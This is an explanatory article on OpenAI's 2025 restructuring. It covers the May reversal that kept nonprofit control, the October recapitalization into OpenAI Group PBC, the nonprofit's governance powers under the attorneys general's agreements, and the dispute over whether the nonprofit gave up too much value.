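# OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: the May reversal, the October recapitalization and the question of nonprofit control

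## Why did OpenAI drop its plan to end nonprofit control?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business, and the charity's board has controlled the business since 2019. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended this control, but it dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025. On 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The charity (legally OpenAI, Inc., and since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation) holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the directors. People still dispute how much control this gives the charity and why OpenAI changed course in May.

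### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted to keep Google, which then owned the leading AI laboratory, from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's legal purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

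OpenAI (2024) puts its cash donations at $137 million, far less than the roughly $10 billion it estimated in 2019 for building AGI. The nonprofit therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, on unusual terms. The nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the subsidiary, so its board ran the business directly and did not depend on shareholder votes. The operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit. A cap limited investors' profits, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. Altman listed these terms for a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and testified that they kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) later cited this testimony in its appeal to the attorneys general.

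Six months after that testimony, in November 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to remove him, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the employees threatened to quit, and Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board.

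Both sides have cited the episode since. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the employees all had an interest in the for-profit, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. OpenAI argued the opposite in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to the attorney general of California, saying that the nonprofit emerged "stronger than ever" because it went on to add five independent directors, a tighter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

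A charity has no owners who could sue its directors, and state law gives much of that role to the attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them in this case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The argument over OpenAI was first about price and later about purpose, and these officials can invoke a rule on each. Donated assets have to stay in the charitable sector, so a for-profit successor generally has to pay fair market value for them, as Fortune (2024) explained. A charity must also use its assets for the particular purpose for which it received them.

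### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation that writes a public benefit into its charter. For OpenAI, that benefit would be its mission. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns and the interests of others whom the corporation's conduct materially affects. The directors may therefore favor public goals even where this hurts sales or profits. *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) stresses this difference from a conventional company.

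The larger change was in who would control OpenAI. Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire a staff and take up charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would keep a block of shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, but it would lose control of the company, including the power to dismiss the chief executive or hold back a product for the sake of the mission. The announcement left open what would happen to the profit cap and who would govern AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much room to become a "normal company".

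OpenAI's stated reason for the plan was to raise capital. It wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had already raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. Those investors' contracts let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

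The Japanese group SoftBank set a similar condition in March 2025. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) provides for a second payment of up to $30 billion, which would drop to $10 billion if OpenAI failed to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. An economic waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, so the condition concerned the profit caps and whatever would replace them. Some investors may well have also wanted to end nonprofit control, since a board that can stop a product for humanity's sake is a risk to them, but SoftBank's published terms did not require it.

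### Pressure from the states, the courts and former employees

The consumer group Public Citizen had been writing to the attorneys general since the crisis of 2023. In a letter to California's attorney general dated 30 September 2024, Public Citizen (2024) argued that a conversion would require OpenAI to give up the nonprofit's assets for charitable use. It cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

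Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024. Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI that her office should see the terms of any deal before closing, and that charitable assets should not pass to private interests "without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). OpenAI was then treating the matter as one of price, and its board chair, Bret Taylor, answered that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake".

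California followed on 6 December, when a deputy to Attorney General Rob Bonta asked OpenAI what its assets were worth and how it planned to transfer them. The deputy cited clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation under which those assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Six days later Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop the conversion, arguing that startups could otherwise enjoy a charity's tax status until they began to make money.

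Musk, by then the owner of the rival company xAI, had sued in 2024 to block the conversion. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after its lawyers had argued that he sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) recounts. Long before that, the case had given other people a place to put their arguments. The Obsolete Newsletter describes two briefs from December 2024. In one, the advocacy group Encode called control over AGI development a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. In the other, Jennings listed what she would review:

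- whether the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets would be lost or impaired
- whether any for-profit would adhere to that purpose
- whether the directors were meeting their fiduciary duties, that is, acting loyally and carefully for the charity
- whether the deal passed Delaware's "entire fairness" test, under which a court examines both the bargaining and the price

Purpose had by now moved to the top of the state's list.

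On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two days later twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case for permission to file a brief. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). They argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate" the mission. They also recalled that executives had repeatedly stressed to them the importance of the structure, and that it had helped with recruitment, according to *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (The Star, 2025). The judge rejected the brief because it offered factual assertions, while the motions before her concerned questions of law. In its May letter to Bonta,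 OpenAI quoted the brief as evidence of the value of the structure, which it had by then decided to keep.

The fullest legal case against the plan came in the Not For Private Gain letter, which bears the date 17 April. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and several professors of corporate law. They addressed it to Bonta and Jennings and, Fortune reported, shared it with the nonprofit's board. Their argument has five premises:

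1. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one means to that end. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, even commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to assist that project instead.
2. People who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a Delaware case of 1991, an act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose lies outside the corporation's powers. Approval by disinterested directors does not cure this.
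3. Nonprofit control keeps profit subordinate to the mission. OpenAI wrote as much in 2019, and Altman testified to it in 2023.
4. The December plan would pass control to PBC directors who must consider shareholders' returns, and whom neither the public nor an attorney general could sue for neglecting the mission.
5. No price makes up for the loss. A foundation for health care and education, however rich, would have nothing like the nonprofit's present influence over how AGI comes about.

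To support the last premise, the signatories compared the plan to a hypothetical nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They concluded that removing nonprofit control would breach the directors' duty and asked the two attorneys general to stop it.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that nonprofit control works. The signatories themselves said that OpenAI had rushed safety testing, broken a promise of computing power for safety research and pushed departing staff into severe non-disparagement agreements, all while the nonprofit was in charge. They responded to this problem in a footnote, arguing that if a company violates an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

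OpenAI objected that a charity unable to raise capital would fall behind companies with no charitable duty, and would then control very little. Chan Loui, who doubted that any sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, granted that this argument had some force, since the nonprofit could not pursue its purpose without investment. The signatories replied that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps, but not why a simpler capital structure required an end to nonprofit control. They seem to have been right. SoftBank's terms fit their reading, and OpenAI soon found that it could simplify its capital structure without ending nonprofit control.

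### The reversal of 5 May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. Much of the December plan stayed in place. The company would still become a PBC with the same mission, and the nonprofit would still receive a large block of shares. The company would also drop its profit cap. Altman wrote to employees that the cap had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, and that OpenAI was now moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He did give up the aim of making the PBC independent of the nonprofit, as Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) noted.

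Taylor said the board changed course after it had listened to civic leaders and held a "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office more bluntly attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Lawyers for the two states had argued that the public mission must survive the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jennings had hired a Manhattan law firm and the financial advisers Moelis & Company for the talks. Her spokesman told the newspaper that state intervention of this kind "does not happen often".

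SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told a press conference on 13 May that "nothing has really changed" and that SoftBank had expected something like the reversal, NBC DFW reported, though OpenAI still had to finish restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft, with at least $13 billion invested or committed, had not yet approved the new plan. It wanted to preserve the value of that investment, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

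The attorneys general probably mattered most. OpenAI and Delaware both name them, and they had clear legal standing to challenge the deal on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries, whereas Musk had to fight for standing in court. Timing gave them more leverage, because a lawsuit by either state could easily have run past the end of 2025, and OpenAI would then have stood to lose up to $20 billion of SoftBank's money. Keeping nonprofit control was a small concession by comparison, if Goto's reaction is any guide.

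The influence of the petition and the open letter is harder to judge. OpenAI credited "civic leaders", yet ten days after the announcement it complained to Bonta that the petition of 9 April "advances serious misconceptions". Jennings had been asking about charitable purpose since December, and the open letter reached the board less than three weeks before the decision. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025, before either document appeared, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defense against Musk, who had just led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Musk's bid may therefore have contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control.

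All of this is inference from timing and incentives. OpenAI had reason to describe a demand as a dialogue, Jennings had reason to claim credit, and neither disclosed in their public statements what the officials told the board.

### What the announcement left open

OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would keep "control" but had not defined the term. Axios observed that the board could in theory still dismiss Altman but was now "much more tightly under his control". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also expressed doubt in his title, *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*.

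In a more detailed follow-up on 12 May, some of the open letter's signatories examined what would remain of six safeguards in the existing structure (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Because OpenAI had published few details, they assumed that the defaults of Delaware law would apply.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit is subordinate to the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
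| Leaders owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Charter commitment to stop competing and assist | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

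The mission would lose its priority because a PBC's directors, whoever appoints them, must balance it against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who put profit first, but a successor would have the same duty in the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. A controlling shareholder also has less power than the nonprofit had as manager, since it elects directors and votes on fundamental transactions but does not run the business day to day. The attorneys general could not make up for this loss of control, because they have authority over the mission only through the nonprofit's board. Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's public benefit, and the signatories knew of no reported case of one doing so since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier.

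They proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation state a duty to put the mission above all other interests. To make that duty enforceable, they proposed that the nonprofit have at least the powers it held under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire directors and executives. Failing that, they said, OpenAI should set up another form of independent oversight.

OpenAI resolved some of these objections three days later, in a letter to Bonta dated 15 May. It promised the nonprofit "sole power to appoint PBC directors", the power to remove them at any time and for any reason, and a right of consent to any sale or change of mission. But it did not resolve the signatories' main objection, which concerned the directors' duty, because it only restated the Delaware statute's requirement that directors balance three interests.

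The states' review continued through the summer. In September both attorneys general warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers (WHYY, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). On 11 September the board's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion. He also added a commitment that had been missing in May, that the PBC's charter and governance would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". Other decisions remained subject to the ordinary balancing of interests. The October agreements with the two states similarly limited the commitment to safety and security. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that they did not extend it to matters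 such as lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

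## What powers did the nonprofit keep in October 2025?

The nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors and to block its decisions on safety and security, but gave up the right to manage the company. OpenAI agreed to these terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware's attorney general secured almost identical terms in a Statement of No Objection the next day. About ten of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs matter for control. Further details are in the company's public certificate of incorporation, and in a contract and a board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

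### The chain of control

The nonprofit's board controls the company through Class N common stock, a class of shares that only the nonprofit holds. As long as the nonprofit keeps this stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them (¶2). The nonprofit's own directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public (¶5).

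Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the nonprofit's 26% stake. The nonprofit could therefore sell its entire stake and still choose the company's board. Bracy (2026) points this out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written on behalf of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. Investors also gain no say over board appointments, however many new shares they buy.

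Under ¶7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it can do any of six things:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines
2. amend the article of its certificate that states the mission
3. sell material assets or enter a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of the whole company
4. issue more Class N stock
5. create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock
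6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock

The last three items close the obvious ways around ¶2, such as giving a friendly investor a rival block of Class N shares.

The directors the nonprofit appoints must normally balance the mission against other interests, as at any PBC. Paragraph 8 makes an exception for safety and security issues, on which the company's certificate must require the board "to consider only the Mission" and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule also covers members of the Safety and Security Committee.

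When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it. It is still a committee of the nonprofit, but the company must now sign a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security (¶9). The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it (¶11). Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members (¶10). The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

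### Staff, directors and notice to the state

Under ¶13 the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, models and operational support it reasonably needs for its mission. A committee of part-time directors can hardly examine a frontier model without such help. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The Delaware Department of Justice counted this access, along with the money, when it judged whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

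In October 2025 the nonprofit had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board (¶14), and the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to such a seat in September 2026. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, partly given by the company's chief compliance officer (¶21). A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board judges who qualifies (¶15).

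The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (¶17), which Delaware law does not require of an ordinary PBC. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock or a move of either headquarters out of the state (¶19). The 21 days start only once the notice contains all material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review it (¶20). The notice period gives the state time to go to court, but no veto.

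Delaware's terms differ very little from California's. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph in a report on OpenAI's compliance. California's adds three provisions that don't affect who controls the company: a commitment to keep both headquarters in the state, a duty to give notice before moving them, and a clause about charitable assets held there for the benefit of Californians.

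### Who could stop an unsafe model?

Suppose the company has built a model that would earn billions of dollars, and the committee believes it would help criminals attack power grids. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Altman or someone he designates then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe to release. Suppose Altman approves it because it falls below the framework's thresholds.

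The committee can still halt the release without showing that the model crossed a threshold or getting the agreement of the company's board. In deciding whether to do so, its members must not consider lost revenue or a fall in the value of anyone's shares, including the nonprofit's own. The company's board could also stop the release, and would have to decide on the same basis.

If the company released the model anyway, it would breach its contract with the nonprofit, whose board could then dismiss the company's directors and appoint others. California could take a breach of the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under it (¶24). Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee itself allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members would then have failed in their duty to the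 mission.

Directors could still consider money indirectly. A director might argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, so halting the model would harm the mission. OpenAI used much the same reasoning to justify the restructuring. Paragraph 8 forbids directors to pursue profit for its own sake in a safety decision, but it would be hard to stop them from valuing profit as a means to the mission. The paragraph also names only the board and the committee, so it does not clearly cover an executive's initial approval of a release.

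By contrast, the company's directors would weigh shareholders' returns as well as the mission when deciding how much to charge hospitals for a safe model, or whether to sign an exclusive partnership with a retailer. They could choose the more profitable option even if another would do more for the mission. The committee would have no vote on these decisions. If the nonprofit replaced the directors, the new ones would have the same duty, and it could veto a partnership only if the deal fell under one of the six matters in ¶7.

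### Gaps in the wording

Much depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", a phrase the memorandum does not define. Paragraph 8 extends it to "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role, so it covers whatever the committee properly handles. But a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board sets the limits of the committee's authority, and OpenAI has published neither that resolution nor the contract that creates the approval right. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain still could not tell what the committee was entitled to approve.

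The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, expected OpenAI to use this gap. It predicted that the company might treat most business decisions, including pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power, as outside the phrase. Shareholders' interests would then shape most of its strategy, and the mission-only rule would apply where following it required little sacrifice. Mowshowitz quoted this objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, his response to the deal.

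The objection is stronger for some of these decisions than for others. Few people would call pricing a safety matter. Release dates are probably within the committee's reach, since ¶9 mentions "model development and deployment" and the power to halt a release lets the committee delay it. Computing power is more worrying, because the amount safety researchers receive can determine how well OpenAI understands a model, yet the company could easily present this as a budget question. Partnerships can also raise security questions, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

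The memorandum also gives the nonprofit less control over removing directors than over appointing them. The word "sole" in ¶2 applies only to appointments, and the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain objected that investors could use this power against directors they considered too attached to the mission.

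For now the threat looks remote. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the two-thirds threshold counts all of them, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the shares that the nonprofit did not own in October 2025. They could not get there without Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the company. The nonprofit would also choose the replacements. The protection would weaken if the nonprofit sold its ordinary shares or new investors diluted them, so its financial stake matters somewhat for control.

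A larger risk is that the nonprofit could give the power away. Paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock, and Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so. The nonprofit would lose its right to appoint directors and the six approval rights in ¶7, including the one that protects the mission-only rule from amendment. The committee's contract might survive, since ¶9 does not tie it to the stock, but the nonprofit would no longer choose who runs the other party to it. Surrendering the stock is not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice, but it would presumably count as a change of control, and the directors would have to explain to two attorneys general how it served the mission.

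The nonprofit cannot hire or fire the chief executive directly. Only the company's board can. Doing so requires the votes of two-thirds of its nonemployee directors under the October 2025 bylaws, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The analysis comes from David Schizer, a Columbia University law professor who testified for Musk.

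The new threshold made little difference at first. The company's board had six nonemployee directors in October 2025, so four votes were enough, the same as a majority of the full board of seven. With eight nonemployee directors, it would take six votes, one more than a majority of the full board of nine. The extra step matters more, because if the company's directors supported the chief executive, the nonprofit's board would have to replace enough of them and then wait for the new board to vote. Mowshowitz wanted the nonprofit to have this power directly because he thought the extra step could matter a lot when events moved quickly.

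### Compared with the old structure and the December 2024 plan

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain compared the nonprofit's powers under the October recapitalization with those under OpenAI's previous structure and its original restructuring plan. The results were as follows.

| Component | Structure of 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit is subordinate to the mission | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
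| Nonprofit control | Yes, as manager | No | Over safety and security; sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit's role as manager | No | Over the nonprofit's use of its powers and OpenAI's compliance with the agreements |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
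| Charter commitment to stop competing and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes |

Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could have ordered the company not to release the unsafe model, and could also have given orders about prices or partnerships. Under the December 2024 plan, it would have had only a minority shareholder's powers, while the company's directors weighed the danger against the profits. Under the October terms, it can stop the model's release but can't give orders about the rest of the business.

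The nonprofit can still object to a particular system on safety grounds, but it no longer has a general right to decide what happens to AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it. OpenAI could therefore have chosen never to sell AGI if selling it was bad for humanity. The new agreement extends Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI.

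The Charter's commitment to stop competing and assist survived in a weak form. The company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission (¶4). A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concluded that it does not legally bind the company.

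State oversight may have grown in practice even though its legal scope shrank. The attorneys general used to have authority over a nonprofit that managed everything, and that nonprofit now has fewer powers. In exchange, they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI, twice a year with members of the nonprofit's board and quarterly with senior people at the company (¶18).

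Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan and a significant downgrade from the old structure. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it protected the mission better than the earlier proposals. Mowshowitz, who thought the financial terms amounted to theft, wrote that the control terms were "better than I expected" and had "real teeth". He considered them about as good as one could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. He also thought they mattered more than the nonprofit's share of the profits, if OpenAI upheld them in spirit. However, he slightly overrated the nonprofit's position, because his summary gave it the sole power to remove directors as well as to appoint them.

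Nearly all members of the nonprofit board that holds these powers also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argued that if those directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and dismiss directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a check on it and would mainly protect the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group wanted the directors to take both roles seriously. It asked OpenAI to appoint a nonprofit director with relevant expertise and a nonprofit chief executive independent of the company, to give the committee full-time staff, and to publish the documents that define the committee's authority.

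## Did the nonprofit give up too much money?

The nonprofit probably gave up too much money if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its investors hope. Before October 2025, the nonprofit had a claim to all profits above the investors' caps. It exchanged that claim for 26% of the company's shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the share price rises far enough. The exchange favors the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but costs it a great deal if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock, so it doesn't depend on the nonprofit's financial stake.

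### How the caps divided profits

A cap limited what an investor could receive to a multiple of the money they had put in. OpenAI set it at 100 times for the first round in 2019, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and OpenAI expected the multiples to fall, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives 100 times as the limit for investors in general. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

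The nonprofit held two financial claims under this system. One was a capped stake, which it received for assets it transferred to the for-profit in 2019. OpenAI told Bonta that an independent valuation had set the size of that stake. The other was the residual, everything left once all the capped holders had received their maximum. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once predicted that "all but a fraction" of the value OpenAI created would return to the world this way. But the residual would be paid last, and the company could reinvest all its cash instead of paying anyone, so the nonprofit might have waited decades for the money or never received it.

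### What the nonprofit received instead

The recapitalization converted all these interests into ordinary shares that rise and fall in value together. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The warrant runs for 15 years. If the share price has risen more than tenfold by then, the nonprofit receives additional shares, with more shares the higher the price. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion for the nonprofit to receive any, or even more if it issues new shares in the meantime. OpenAI's public description omits the formula for the number of shares.

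Mowshowitz reports that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated capped investors could receive about $272 billion in all. By a rough calculation, the nonprofit would get everything the company paid out over its lifetime above that amount under the caps, whereas with shares it gets 26% of all payouts.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
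| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two are equal at about $368 billion ($272 billion divided by 0.74). OpenAI's valuation was already well above that when the deal closed.

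These figures depend on the $272 billion estimate, which Mowshowitz thought was too low when Levine made it. OpenAI has raised more money since, and if the newer investors had also had caps, their maximum returns would also have been paid before the residual. The existing caps may also have been due to rise. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap of 100 times would increase by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling it after four increases. If every cap had grown at that rate, capped investors could have received about $564 billion, and the nonprofit would have needed a total payout above roughly $760 billion to do better under the caps. But some of the $272 billion may have belonged to the nonprofit itself through its own capped stake.

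The table also treats a dollar in 2045 as equal to a dollar today. Discounting future money would reduce the residual's value most, since the nonprofit would have received it last. Uncertainty would raise the residual's value. If OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing, the average payout would be $500 billion, and the residual would be worth $364 billion on average, compared with $228 billion if the $500 billion were certain. The 26% stake would be worth $130 billion either way. The residual is worth more when extreme success is a real possibility, and OpenAI's fundraising has depended on persuading investors that it is.

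### "Potentially the largest theft in human history"

Mowshowitz's case against the deal rests on this point. He wrote that most of OpenAI's expected future profits lie above $1 trillion, so most of them still belonged to the nonprofit before the conversion. He put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought more than $500 billion was plausible, but left the full calculation to others. He did not rely on the journalist Garrison Lovely's much more extreme calculation, which he called "deeply silly". Lovely had used an economist's assumptions about AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, a scenario in which Microsoft would have received less than 1%.

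Mowshowitz called the deal "potentially the largest theft in human history", including "potentially" only because the sell-off of Soviet assets might have been larger. Many media reports called the outcome a win for the nonprofit. He thought most of them had been fooled into judging it against the December 2024 plan, and compared the deal to talking a mugger into taking only half your money.

Mowshowitz's higher figure, a loss of $500 billion, conflicts with his own later correction. He first believed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's interest, then acknowledged that it was included. If the whole company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit kept $130 billion, the nonprofit lost at most $370 billion. If it kept the same share, a loss of $500 billion would require a company worth at least $676 billion, even if every other investor had been entitled to nothing.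 Mowshowitz did expect OpenAI to be worth more than its official price, and had in mind a reported plan to go public at $1 trillion.

The lower figure is possible, but it requires the nonprofit's old claim to have been worth more than $380 billion, leaving less than $120 billion for Microsoft, the employees and everyone else. That would be true only if most of OpenAI's value came from scenarios where it becomes far larger than any existing company. With a less extreme spread of outcomes, and counting the warrant in the nonprofit's favor, the loss looks more like $100 billion to $200 billion, which is still a huge sum for a charity to give up.

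The Midas Project, quoted by Mowshowitz, made a more cautious version of the argument. It estimated that humanity was surrendering "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" it was already entitled to, and suggested that OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". Mowshowitz agreed, but added that the record looks better counted from the beginning, because the nonprofit had turned $137 million in cash donations into a $130 billion stake.

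### Did Microsoft gain at the nonprofit's expense?

Mowshowitz also suspected that some of the nonprofit's share had gone to Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft held roughly 27% after the recapitalization, or 32.5% without the effect of recent funding rounds. Mowshowitz read the 32.5% as Microsoft's part of the for-profit before the nonprofit received any shares. On that reading, giving the nonprofit 26% would have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 24%, three percentage points less than it actually had. Those three points were worth about $15 billion. He guessed that Microsoft had insisted on a larger stake than the nonprofit's.

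The inference fails if the 32.5% already took the nonprofit's share into account, as it appears to have done. New investors bought about 4% of OpenAI in the October 2024 round, and SoftBank's March 2025 round, for up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, accounted for about 13%. Together these rounds would have diluted earlier holders by about 17%, enough to reduce 32.5% to 27%. The two companies have not published their calculation, so the match could be a coincidence, but dilution can explain the drop without a hidden transfer.

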